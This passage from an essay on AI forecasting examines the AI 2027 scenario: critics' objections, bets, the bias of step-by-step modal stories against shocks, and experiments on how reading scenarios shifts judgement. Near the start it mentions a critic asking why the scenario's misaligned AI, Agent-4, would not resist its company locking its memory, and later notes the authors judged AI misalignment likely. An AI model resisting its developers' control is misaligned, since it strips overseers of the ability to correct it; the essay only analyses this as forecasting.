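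Alexander lists more things he changed his mind about. He came away thinking, for example, that AI will frighten governments with its hacking before it helps anyone make a biological weapon, and that safety may depend on a handful of people inside the leading company. It is hard to know how much of this came from writing the scenario. Alexander was working with specialists, and he credits the research supplements with turning the scenario from a "cool story" into a serious contribution to the debate. Someone who had read the supplements and argued with Kokotajlo, without drafting any of the scenario, might have changed their mind about many of the same things.

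Lifland and Griffin's *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* (2024) also reports feedback from a workshop where each participant wrote a five-stage scenario running from the present to superintelligence. They then discussed these in groups of three, asking, for instance, how their own forecasts would change if the first few stages came true. Nearly all of the 23 people who returned the feedback form said the workshop had been a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the main benefit was that it got people to do something they had already wanted to do. People who had chosen to attend were likely to enjoy it, and nobody compared them with a group that spent the same hours building a model or listing probabilities. The claim that writing scenarios improves the writers' judgement is plausible, but the evidence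 for it consists almost entirely of their own reports.

### Critics, bets and readers

Better evidence supports the argument that a story gives critics specific claims to dispute. Within weeks of publication, people were disputing individual scenes. Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, would let the company lock its shared memory without fighting back. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and admitted that he had considered it but not changed the story. He suggested some possible explanations, including that the AI might be much better at research than at office politics. The analyst Azeem Azhar argued that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17% or more. The AI Futures Project replied that the computing power used for the largest AI was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% cost increase means a delay of about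 six weeks.

These exchanges are more productive than arguing about whether AI is overhyped, because each side can see what would settle the point. But the criticisms that changed the authors' forecasts most came from Johnson and titotal and were about the timelines model. A table of probabilities published with the same code, but without the story, would have drawn the same corrections. The story was more useful for politics and institutions, where the authors had no model to inspect. Harms, for instance, doubted that one American company would be clearly ahead, and expected companies to release their most advanced models instead of keeping them for internal use.

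The authors also wanted the scenario to be checkable later, and invited sceptics to bet against it. Diego Basch bet $100 that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit risked $800 to win $100 by betting that, by April 2028, AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. Basch's bet has one judge, while Kulveit's needs a panel drawn from three named people and the three best AIs of the day to compare two whole stories. A story contains many checkable claims, but judging its overall accuracy also requires deciding how much each claim should count.

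The scenario also contained fewer useful bets than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project reported that most of the offers it received were in effect bets on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. It asked instead for conditional bets on what would follow if one did happen. A list of twenty conditional forecasts would have made such bets easier to arrange.

In his 2021 post, Kokotajlo fully expected events to diverge quickly from his story, and he proposed a stricter standard for anyone grading him. Critics who wanted to hold the divergence against his judgement, he wrote, should produce an equally detailed story they had written in 2021 that turned out more accurate. This is a fair way to compare two forecasters, since a vague prediction is easier to get right, but a poor way to decide whether a forecast deserves belief. If nobody else wrote such a story that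 year, Kokotajlo wins by default, however inaccurate his own was.

Another argument for the story is the size of its audience. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, wrote that its readers numbered in the millions and included Vice President JD Vance. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He believes that a story feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more willing to finish it. That is probably true, but a visit to a website doesn't show that anyone reached the end, and Alexander's existing readership and the press coverage also helped. A large audience is also only an argument for stories as a way to communicate, since it would help a wrong forecast just as much.

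### The costs the authors concede

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* lists several costs of its own method, and they overlap a good deal with the critics' objections.

One drawback of a scenario is that readers can't tell which parts the authors are confident about, or which parts the conclusion depends on. The authors note that it would be awkward to write that "with 38% probability" the United States nationalises AGI. They recommend footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements, as in *AI 2027*. These help patient readers, but the team's experience with that title shows that they do little for everyone else. Scenarios take longer to read than a page of principles, so the authors also advise giving busy policymakers a short list of the main ideas.

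Scenario writers can also mislead themselves. Working out a story in detail may make them more confident while they remain confused about the parts they glossed over, and the authors note that people tend to rate easily imagined events as more likely. They still think, without offering evidence, that scenario scrutiny leaves people less confused than abstract argument does. They also think outside reviewers can catch much of the remaining confusion.

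The authors regard anchoring, or becoming too attached to one path, as perhaps the biggest risk. They therefore recommend choosing policies that would also work in many other plausible futures, and writing many scenarios with different starting conditions and branches. This is close to what scenario planners do, and hard to reconcile with publishing one main story named after a single year.

### Private drafts, several stories and probability trees

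Writers can benefit from a scenario without publishing it. A company or ministry, for example, could find a hole in its plan by drafting one. The AI Futures Project says that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing. Only six people from Lifland and Griffin's workshop agreed to share their stories, three of them anonymously, but the others presumably learned something too. The remaining arguments do depend on publication, since strangers can't dispute or check a story they haven't seen. Even then, a team could publish a dated list of the story's main predictions instead of the whole story.

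The benefits to the writers also came from working through many stories rather than one. While writing *AI 2027*, the team explored many other branches and could compare them with its discarded drafts and tabletop exercises. Readers received one path with a fork near the end, so they were much less able than the team to see which events recurred and which appeared only once. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that consulted the AI 2027 team, published a set of scenarios instead.

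Another option is a probability tree, a diagram that splits at each uncertain event, with a probability on every branch. A tree shows how confident the author is at each step, which a story does not show. It also makes disagreements easy to locate, because two people can compare their numbers branch by branch. Forecasters have done something similar without a diagram. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 worried about it spent eight weeks in 2023 making and discussing forecasts to find out why they disagreed.

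A tree of possible outcomes grows quickly. With three outcomes at each of ten steps there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different paths, and nobody can think through that many in detail. Trees therefore tend to have a few broad steps, which can hide the same gaps as a slogan. For example, the endpoint "The US reaches AGI first: 60%" leaves out what the US does next. A tree is better for showing how uncertain its author is about questions already on the list, while drafting a story is better for finding questions to add. A team could draft a story first and then publish the tree, or publish both. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, combined scenario planning with probability forecasts in a two-day workshop on AI policy in 2023.

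The AI Futures Project hoped other people would write the missing stories. It offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario, along with $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast. Some people responded. A writer called Yitzi wrote a scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. *AI 2027: Rogue Replication Timeline* branches off in mid-2026 and has its own supporting forecasts. But Lifland said on AXRP in 2026 that he was disappointed by how little high-quality work had built on AI 2027, especially given the attention it received, and that the alternative scenarios weren't as exciting as the team had hoped.

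The small prize may partly explain the shortage of strong rivals. The team had spent more than a year on its own scenario, with up to three people working full time, and $2,500 would pay for little of that work. Critics who think the whole exercise is falsely precise also have little reason to write another scenario. The shortage made the risk of anchoring worse, because people who wanted a detailed, widely read account of how superhuman AI might arrive still had mainly one to choose from.

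## Whether the most likely story is a fair picture of the future

AI 2027 may be the only detailed picture of superhuman AI's arrival that many readers have, because few others exist. The authors wrote much of it by asking, at each important step, what seemed most likely to happen next. A story written this way, called a modal story, can turn out quite unlike the futures its writer expects, even if every choice was sensible.

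Suppose each day in June has a 30% chance of rain, whatever the weather was the day before. "Dry" is the better guess for every day, so the most likely sequence is thirty dry days. But the chance of a completely dry June is about one in 44,000, and an ordinary June has about nine wet days.

### Shocks that never enter the story

The authors know about this problem. In a blog post that followed *AI 2027*, they replied to Yitzi's alternative scenario. They agreed that its delays could happen and offered an example. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance. Each will probably not happen, so a writer who always picks the likelier outcome leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is

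1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

| How many of the three shocks happen | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| One | 44% |
| Two | 19% |
| All three, as in Yitzi's story | 3% |

A story without shocks is still the best guess for anyone who has to say exactly which shocks will happen. It has a 34% chance, while a market crash with no war or unrest has about 15%. But the best guess for the number of shocks alone is one.

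The 66% assumes that the shocks are independent, which is doubtful because a war over Taiwan would probably crash the stock market. If neither ever happened without the other, the chance of at least one shock would fall to 51%. But the list of shocks ends with "etc", and two more independent shocks at 30% each would raise the 66% to 83%.

Lifland gave a similar example on AXRP. If something "super crazy" has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who goes month by month will always decide that it doesn't happen. The vote on Agent-4 comes 30 months after AI 2027's publication, and over 30 months the chance of at least one such event is

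1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

In this example, whether the story includes an extraordinary event depends on the length of the steps. A writer who covered the same 30 months in a single step would include one, because it is more likely than not to happen in that time. At 3% a month, a step has to last about 23 months before the event becomes the more likely outcome. Monthly chapters therefore lead a writer to leave out surprises, even if the writer fully expects some.

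Picking the most likely next event at each step doesn't always produce the most likely complete story. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a government will regulate AI, which it can do in only one way, and a 60% chance that it will instead follow one of ten equally likely policies. A writer working step by step first chooses no regulation, because that is more likely, and then picks one of the ten policies. The resulting story has a 6% chance of happening, while the story with regulation has a 40% chance.

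### Why a story without shocks runs early

Max Harms of MIRI called AI 2027 "unrealistically smooth" and blamed the step-by-step method. Harms argued that anyone who has managed a large building or software project knows that it leads to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take by imagining that everything goes to plan. In reality, a president imposes tariffs on chips, a superpower attacks its neighbour, or the head of an important company turns out to be a criminal.

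Harms accepted that the story has no easy fix. Adding a few strange and important events would make its level of strangeness more realistic, but those particular events probably wouldn't happen. Harms also predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast because it had left out some unlikely event that happened anyway, and wished the authors had warned of this more prominently.

Shocks can speed AI up as well as slow it down, but Harms argues that the delays can be much larger. A breakthrough in hardware might bring a milestone forward by some months, while strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation could delay it for decades. A typical future includes some shocks and therefore runs later than the modal story. When Harms wrote, the forecasts for AGI on Metaculus and on Manifold, a prediction market, both peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031. The authors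 were therefore not alone in having a gap between mode and median.

Some shocks would have delayed the story only slightly. Harms had expected disruption around Taiwan to slow progress by September 2027, but became less confident after the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that problems in chip production take time to have an effect. Harms added this correction to a forum copy of the MIRI essay. Companies would still have their installed chips, so a war in the summer of 2027 might hardly affect progress that autumn.

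It is hard to say how much delay the forecasters expected from shocks. Lifland and Jurkovic's models assumed no catastrophes such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no deliberate slowdown and no serious supply chain disruption. The forecasters then adjusted the results for what the models left out. Schwarz reports in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that this adjustment moved the FutureSearch forecasters' median from January 2032 to November 2033, although the same post describes the shift as about a year. The main reasons were that governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and the leading companies might stumble or give superhuman coders less than full priority. Lifland's adjustment was about two years, but part of it reflected doubts about the model itself.

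In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had been unclear about what their forecasts included. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but in practice they had not thought much about this, and some of them had assumed that such slowdowns were excluded. They therefore can't have consistently relied on shocks to explain why their medians were later than 2027. Since then they have forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who wants to know when a milestone will actually arrive now has to add an allowance for government intervention to the forecast dates.

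Harms's explanation also fits the story's events better than its year. The step-by-step method explains why nothing goes badly wrong with the economy or chip supplies along the way. But the team took the year 2027 from Kokotajlo's median at the time, not from adding up a series of smooth steps.

### How the grouping of outcomes changes the answer

The "most likely" outcome also depends on how a forecaster divides up the possibilities. In the invented distribution used earlier to explain the mode, 2027 is the most likely year, with a 20% chance. But if the forecaster is asked only whether the milestone will arrive by the end of 2027 or later, "later" has a 70% chance and "by the end of 2027" has 30%. The same forecaster could therefore describe either a story set in 2027 or one set "some time after 2027" as the most likely outcome.

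The median doesn't have this problem. If half the probability falls before some day in 2029, that day is the median whether the forecaster counts in months or decades. But a median requires outcomes that have an order, as dates do. Wars, election winners and AI goals have no such order, so a story that includes them can't be the median story, even if it uses a median date.

How a writer groups the possible AI goals can change how the story ends. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AIs are well aligned and a 10% chance of each of seven different misaligned goals. A writer who compares all eight possibilities picks alignment, and the story ends well. A writer who first asks whether the AIs are aligned picks misalignment, which has a combined 70% chance, and then chooses among the seven goals. Lifland has said that the team took the second approach, judging misalignment more likely overall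 and then choosing one of the most likely specific goals.

This was reasonable, because whether AIs will turn against people matters more to most readers than exactly which goals the AIs have. The team treated technical breakthroughs similarly. Lifland has explained that if the writers had asked each month whether each possible improvement in algorithms would arrive, they might never have included any. But they expected some to arrive before the superhuman coder, so they chose likely candidates, including neuralese, and placed them just before it.

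They could have handled shocks the same way, by first asking whether something would seriously disrupt AI development before October 2027 and, if so, choosing the most likely disruption. On their own illustrative figures, the answer would have been yes. Instead, they considered the crash, the war and the unrest one at a time and left each out. They included breakthroughs as a group but judged disruptions individually, which made the story faster than it would have been if they had treated both alike. This may not have been deliberate, since a writer tracing how AI improves will naturally think of breakthroughs as part of the plot and of wars as interruptions.

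### Why median inputs need not give a median date

A similar problem affects the numerical models. It explains why the AI Futures Project can get one date by setting every input to its median and another from the median of its simulations, even though each input is as likely to be too high as too low.

A small example shows why they don't. Suppose a project has two independent steps, and each is equally likely to take 3, 6 or 12 months. The median for each step is 6 months, so using the medians gives a total of 12. But the two steps can combine in nine equally likely ways, with these totals in months:

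6, 9, 9, 12, 15, 15, 18, 18, 24

The middle value for the total is 15 months. The total is usually longer than 12 months because a slow step takes 6 months longer than the median, while a fast one saves only 3.

Lifland's estimates are much more lopsided. In the more detailed of the two original models, he gave a median of 6 months (at 2024's pace of progress) for AIs to learn to write software without tests or other outside feedback, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months. The lower end is about 5 months below the median, and the upper end is 39 months above it. The model adds up seven gaps of this kind, whose medians total 42.5 months. The median of the sum will normally be longer than that.

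The size of the difference depends on how closely the steps are related. If both steps in the small example were always equally slow or fast, the total could only be 6, 12 or 24 months, and the median would be 12 after all. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that their gaps were positively correlated, which reduces the difference without removing it.

Setting every input to its median can also make the forecast date too late. In the simpler model, a constant doubling time is the middle option between an accelerating trend and a slowing one, so a run with median inputs uses it and leaves out the 45% chance that Lifland gave to acceleration. In the earlier simplified calculation, that run takes 73 months, but with acceleration it would take 37. A simulation that sometimes uses each curve has a median below 73 months.

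### Possible remedies

One remedy is to choose the shocks at random. For each month, a writer could roll a hundred-sided die and, on a 1, 2 or 3, draw an event from a prepared list. Lifland told AXRP that "maybe we should have sampled more crazy things happening", but he also saw that critics could then mock the story for including a very unlikely event. They would have a point, since adding a market crash to the three-shock example cuts the chance of getting the exact combination right from 34% to 15%. Random selection also makes a single story depend on luck. With a 3% chance each month, about 40% of stories covering 30 months would contain no extraordinary event, and about 6% would contain three or more. The method therefore works properly only if the writer is willing to produce several stories.

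A simpler remedy is to keep the plot and state how many major shocks the author expects. In both of the authors' examples, three shocks at 30% each and thirty at 3% each, the expected number is 0.9. Unlike the 66%, this figure doesn't depend on whether the shocks are independent. The authors could have said in one sentence on the opening page that they expected roughly one major shock before October 2027, that it would probably cause a delay, and that they had not tried to guess which one it would be. Readers could later have checked that claim. A full version would also need an estimate of the delay, which is harder to give.

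The authors could also have centred the story on a median date. Kokotajlo has written that the team was working on an "AI 2032" scenario based on Lifland's median. A median date gives the smallest average error in years, but the median year may be less likely than the modal one, as in the invented distribution, where 2029 has half the chance of 2027. Adding two years to every heading would also leave the story just as smooth, with no explanation for why everything took longer.

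One defender of the 2027 date compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone who expects a project to take six months may list steps that add up to four, leaving two months for delays that nobody can name yet. The four-month list is easier for a colleague to check and criticise, but a client should get the six-month figure. Similarly, when AI 2027 appeared, Kokotajlo's story ran about a year ahead of his median forecast. He could have treated that year as delays missing from the plot and tried to work out what might cause them, instead of just changing the dates in the headings.

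## What experiments show about how scenarios change judgement

A forecaster can leave the delays out of a story and still allow for them in the forecast. Readers may not do so, because the story can change how likely its outcome seems. Researchers have tested the effects of imagined futures since the 1970s, mostly with questions about elections, sales or transport rather than AI.

Experiments have measured several effects of reading a scenario, and these are easy to confuse. Readers may think the scenario's events are more probable, feel surer of their own forecasts, or make less accurate ones. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, someone who raises their estimate of the chance of superhuman AI by 2030 from 2% to 10% thinks it is more probable, but may feel just as unsure as before, and will have improved their forecast if it does arrive by then.

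### Imagining an outcome

According to *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981), people often judge how likely an outcome is by using a mental shortcut, or heuristic. They try to imagine how the present could lead to the outcome, and the more easily they can do so, the more likely they think it is.

Kahneman and Tversky tested which changes to a story come easily to mind. They told students about a Mr Jones, who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car at a junction, and asked them to complete the sentence "If only...". In the version where Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, 33 students changed the route and two changed the time he left. In the version where he had left work early, 16 changed the time and eight changed the route. Nobody wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds sooner.

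The students mostly undid the accident by removing something unusual, which Kahneman and Tversky call a "downhill" change, and rarely by adding something unlikely, an "uphill" change. Kahneman and Tversky think people judge scenarios similarly. A good scenario gets from the present to its outcome through intermediate events, without a significant uphill step. The smoothness that Harms criticised in AI 2027 may therefore be part of what makes it persuasive.

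They also observed, informally, that how plausible a scenario seems depends much more on its least likely step than on how many steps it has. Someone who judged scenarios this way would find one with ten steps that are each 90% likely more plausible than one with three steps that are each 70% likely. But the two are almost equally probable, at 35% and 34%.

Kahneman and Tversky predicted that people would overrate outcomes produced by dramatic events and underrate those produced by slow change. They also expected people to favour an outcome with one plausible story behind it over an outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. AI 2027 has a theft, a leaked memo and a committee vote, while a gradual loss of momentum in AI research gives a writer no obvious scene to describe. Kahneman and Tversky offered these predictions only as hypotheses, and said that research on them was lacking. The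 data on Mr Jones cover how people imagine past events turning out differently, and don't test how people forecast.

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) provides more direct evidence that imagining an event changes forecasts. In one experiment, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

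Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no difference. Tversky and Kahneman's later health survey showed that a causal link can make a combination of events seem more likely, but in Carroll's experiments, imagining the outcome was enough to affect students' estimates. The experiments compared people who imagined opposite outcomes, so the difference could mean that one group's estimates rose, the other's fell, or both.

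In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported a similar effect for events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. This suggests that imagining something can affect what people do as well as what they expect, although imagining the enjoyment may simply have made them want cable more.

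### Listing the ways it could happen

Describing an outcome in more detail can also raise its judged probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. In their theory each description has a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

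P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting a description into parts, called unpacking, tends to increase its total support. Suppose a reader's support for "superhuman AI by 2030" is 6 and for "no superhuman AI by 2030" is 4. The judged probability of superhuman AI is then 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. If someone unpacks the first description into several routes to superhuman AI, with a total support of 9, the probability rises to 9 ÷ 13, or 69%. If they instead unpack the second description into a war, regulation, a chip shortage and a dead end in research, with a total support of 8, the probability falls to 6 ÷ 14, or 43%.

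The numbers are invented, but Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both effects. The theory applies most directly to a list of alternatives, and AI 2027 mainly describes one route. But it describes that route in great detail and only briefly covers the ways AI could take longer, so a reader who weighs the two is comparing a full description with a very sparse one.

According to the theory, when people judge an outcome and its opposite, the two probabilities add up to 100%. When they judge three or more possibilities separately, the total tends to exceed 100%, and the excess is larger for probabilities than for counts. But in experiments reported in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001) found that totals were sometimes too low and sometimes too high, even with only two possibilities. Unpacking an outcome therefore usually raises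 its judged probability, but the theory alone is not enough to calculate the effect on a particular reader.

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to think through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for Japan's economy. Consultants recommend such exercises as a cure for overconfidence because they force people to consider futures they would otherwise dismiss. According to a summary on the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% beforehand, but the average total rose to 158% after the Canadian exercise.

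Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens to Canada, because they should add up to 100%. If an expert gave one outcome 40% as part of such a total, scaling all the probabilities back to 100% would reduce it to about 25%. The experts could have made this correction themselves, but each new scenario was vivid enough that they raised its probability without lowering the others.

Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt their own. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but the scenario exercises misled them more. LeCompte's review, also called *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was larger for specialists than for non-specialists, and larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. Adding detail to the scenarios increased the effect.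 When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the probabilities they had formed during the exercise.

The hedgehogs resisted implausible scenarios out of stubbornness, not because they reasoned better. In studies of how experts explain history, Tetlock and Lebow's *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* found that those with strong theoretical commitments were also more likely to reject suggestions that events they had already explained could easily have gone differently.

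The evidence that scenarios make forecasts less accurate is weaker than the evidence that they make them inconsistent. Econlib reports that the exercise worsened the experts' forecasts by raising their probabilities for events that did not happen. LeCompte describes the evidence for lower accuracy as limited. Canada and Japan are only two cases, and Canada could have turned out differently, since Quebec came within about a percentage point of voting for independence in 1995. If Quebec had left, the exercise might have appeared to improve the experts' forecasts, because it made them take a break-up more seriously.

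This matters for AI 2027 because the people most likely to read it closely are specialists who are willing to consider unusual futures, like the experts whom Tetlock's exercises affected most. A specialist who reads AI 2027, then Yitzi's story of delays, then the rogue replication story could find each convincing and raise the probability of all three. Writing down probabilities that must add up to 100% would reveal the inconsistency.

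### When forecasters read scenarios

Other researchers have given people scenarios and asked them to predict a number. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reviews two of the earlier studies. In 1987 Schnaars and Topol gave people past data together with optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios. The scenarios made the forecasters more confident, but not more accurate. *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (Önkal, Sayım and Gönül, 2013) also compared forecasts made with and without scenarios, and found that scenarios raised confidence in forecasts given as ranges.

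Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 people read zero, one or two scenarios and then make forecasts for the next fifty years on topics including the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago. Reading any scenario raised confidence. People who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than people who read only one.

Kuhn and Sniezek measured uncertainty separately from confidence by asking participants for ranges that should contain the true value. The number and type of scenarios affected uncertainty. The distinction is useful because a person can feel surer of having thought a question through and still give a wide range.

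Goodwin and his colleagues ran an experiment with 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey. The students saw graphs of the past 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets, and forecast demand for the next week. One group of 23 saw only the graphs. Another 23 also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and the remaining 22 read more extreme versions of both.

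The researchers had generated the graphs by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units, so the best forecast for every product was 125. They could therefore measure each student's error exactly.

| Group | Average error of the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Graphs only | 16.9 units |
| Graphs and mild scenarios | 24.3 units |
| Graphs and extreme scenarios | 23.4 units |
| Forecasting software, for comparison | 10.7 units |

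The scenarios increased the error by roughly 40%. Goodwin and colleagues think the students focused on whichever scenario agreed with the latest week on the graph and discounted the other. If demand had risen by chance that week, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain the rise, and the students gave the week even more weight.

The scenarios did not eliminate overconfidence either. Each student estimated the chance that actual demand would fall within 5% of the forecast. The researchers used these answers to calculate the standard deviation the students expected, a measure of the typical distance from the average. The true standard deviation was 12.5 units for the steadier products and 25 for the others. The students' answers implied about 5 or 6 units on average, whichever group they were in and however noisy the graph. Of 408 answers, 402 implied too little variation.

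The experiment is limited as a guide to AI 2027 because a computer had produced the demand at random, so the scenarios contained no information about it and paying attention to them could only make a forecast worse. A scenario about AI may contain real information, such as how companies could use AI to speed up their own research. The result still suggests that readers who have both a fast and a slow scenario will not necessarily balance them. They may instead remember whichever one fits the past month's AI news.

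Showing people an opposite scenario can make their forecasts more extreme. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index on the assumption that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts for the assumed scenario and were more confident in them. The opposite scenario should have made no difference, because it described a different possible future.

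These findings cast doubt on one of Lifland's reasons for including the slowdown ending, which was that a single ending might have made the team look more certain than it was. The experiments measured people's confidence in their own forecasts, not how confident they thought the scenario's author was, so they don't show whether he was right. But they give little reason to expect a second ending to make readers more cautious.

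A later review, *Supporting Judgment in Predictive Analytics*, concludes that giving forecasters scenarios has mixed value. It finds that scenarios can make people underestimate uncertainty, but can also make them more willing to accept a statistical model's forecast. The paper's own experiment generally supported these findings. Being more willing to accept the model's forecast helps when the model is better than the person, as the software was in the demand experiment, but is risky when the model contains mistakes, as the original AI 2027 timelines model did.

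### Evidence that scenarios help

Some studies have found the opposite effect on confidence. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had business students use scenarios to think about strategic questions of their own choice, such as a company's profit margin. The students then gave wider ranges for their forecasts. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that this result may differ from Kuhn and Sniezek's because Schoemaker's students knew more about their questions, or because his study had no control group.

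Phadnis and colleagues studied people making real recommendations at three workshops they ran for American transport agencies. Transport executives, government planners and other experts evaluated investments in roads, ports and railways for the next 30 years. Each expert read one detailed scenario and discussed it with others who had read the same one. Later in the day, everyone saw all the scenarios and heard how the investments had fared in each. The experts answered the same questions before the workshop, after the first scenario, and at the end.

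At a workshop for an ocean port, seeing several scenarios changed 198 of 285 judgements but barely changed average confidence, which went from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certainty. By contrast, Kuhn and Sniezek had found that confidence rose, and Schoemaker had found that it fell.

The single scenarios moved the experts' judgements in a more predictable direction. When experts changed their minds about an investment their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% for all investments. For investments the group had found wasteful, 69% were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their minds about half as often as the average.

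This is perhaps the closest parallel to an official who reads AI 2027 and then has to choose policies. The official may come to prefer measures that would work in that story, such as better security against Chinese theft, over measures that would matter more in a slower future. The study can't isolate the size of this effect. It had no control group, so some experts might have changed their answers merely because they had to answer twice. The groups' own votes also determined which investments counted as useful, so a persuasive speaker could have influenced both the votes and the later judgements.

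After seeing several scenarios, 27 experts at a federal agency became more willing to keep their options open, which suits long-term planning. They chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects to setting money aside. The share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

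Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, compared scenarios directly with forecasts. Participants recommended a way to manage a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options similarly, but those who saw scenarios more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of futures. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

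Scenarios can also reduce hindsight bias, the habit of remembering one's old forecasts as closer to the truth than they were. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock's experts worked through scenarios about the actual conditions of the past, they remembered their predictions more accurately, though some bias remained. When they imagined alternative histories, however, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%.

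That inconsistency may be avoidable. In a later forecasting tournament, researchers trained some participants to develop scenarios and others to reason about probability. The scenario training covered what drives events and how to consider best and worst cases, but it also included instructions to make probabilities add up to 100% and to avoid predicting too much change. The training took less than an hour a year, and Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes it as a rare success among attempts to train people out of their biases. Participants learned to use scenarios alongside rules for checking their estimates, which is very different from reading one finished story.

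Most of this favourable evidence comes from people comparing several scenarios to make a decision, so it supports scenario planning better than scenario forecasting. It also concerns the quality of decisions more than the accuracy of predictions, and a planner who pays extra attention to the worst case may choose well while overestimating how likely it is.

### Testing a forecast's readers

The table groups the studies by what they measured.

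| Effect | Studies and results |
|---|---|
| Belief in the event described | Higher in Carroll, except for the football team's record, and in Tetlock's exercises. Tversky and Koehler found that it rises when the event is unpacked and falls when the alternative is. |
| Confidence | Higher in Schnaars and Topol, Kuhn and Sniezek, Önkal and colleagues and *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*. No clear change in Goodwin and colleagues or Phadnis and colleagues. Lower in Schoemaker, where ranges widened. |
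| Accuracy | Lower in Goodwin and colleagues, with limited evidence of a fall in Tetlock's exercises. No improvement in Schnaars and Topol. |

None of these experiments used AI 2027 or another story about AI, and their results vary too much from task to task to support an estimate of how much AI 2027 changed its readers' judgement. Researchers could measure this by showing the same forecast to different people in different forms.

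Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. One would read a story about AI's next few years. Another would see the authors' probability distribution for when each milestone will arrive, with a short list of their reasons. A third would get both, and the fourth would read an unrelated article. A story contains arguments as well as scenes, so without the list of reasons nobody could tell which had persuaded people. The experiment would need a new forecast, since readers already know what happened in 2025 and 2026.

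Afterwards, participants would estimate the chance that superhuman AI arrives by each of several dates, give a range that they are 80% sure contains the true date, and rate how confident they feel. Asking for both the range and the rating would measure uncertainty separately from confidence, as Kuhn and Sniezek did. Participants would also say what they think the authors' median is. Those answers could be checked on the day of the experiment, so they would show whether a distribution beside the story prevents the mistakes that newspapers made about AI 2027.

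Forecasting accuracy would take longer to measure. A single milestone provides little evidence of anyone's skill, so participants should also forecast perhaps twenty smaller events whose outcomes will be known within a year. Researchers could then calculate a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better.

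Even a clear rise in belief would not show whether the story had corrected people who overlooked a possibility or pushed their estimates too high, which is the question raised by Tversky and Kahneman's Polish experiment. A fifth group could help answer this by seeing the same distribution with a slow story that also fits it. Suppose the distribution gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by a certain date. If the group with the fast story says 45% on average and the group with the slow story says 15%, the choice of story has moved the estimate by 30 points. Both groups saw the authors' 30% estimate, so the story moved at least one group away from it.

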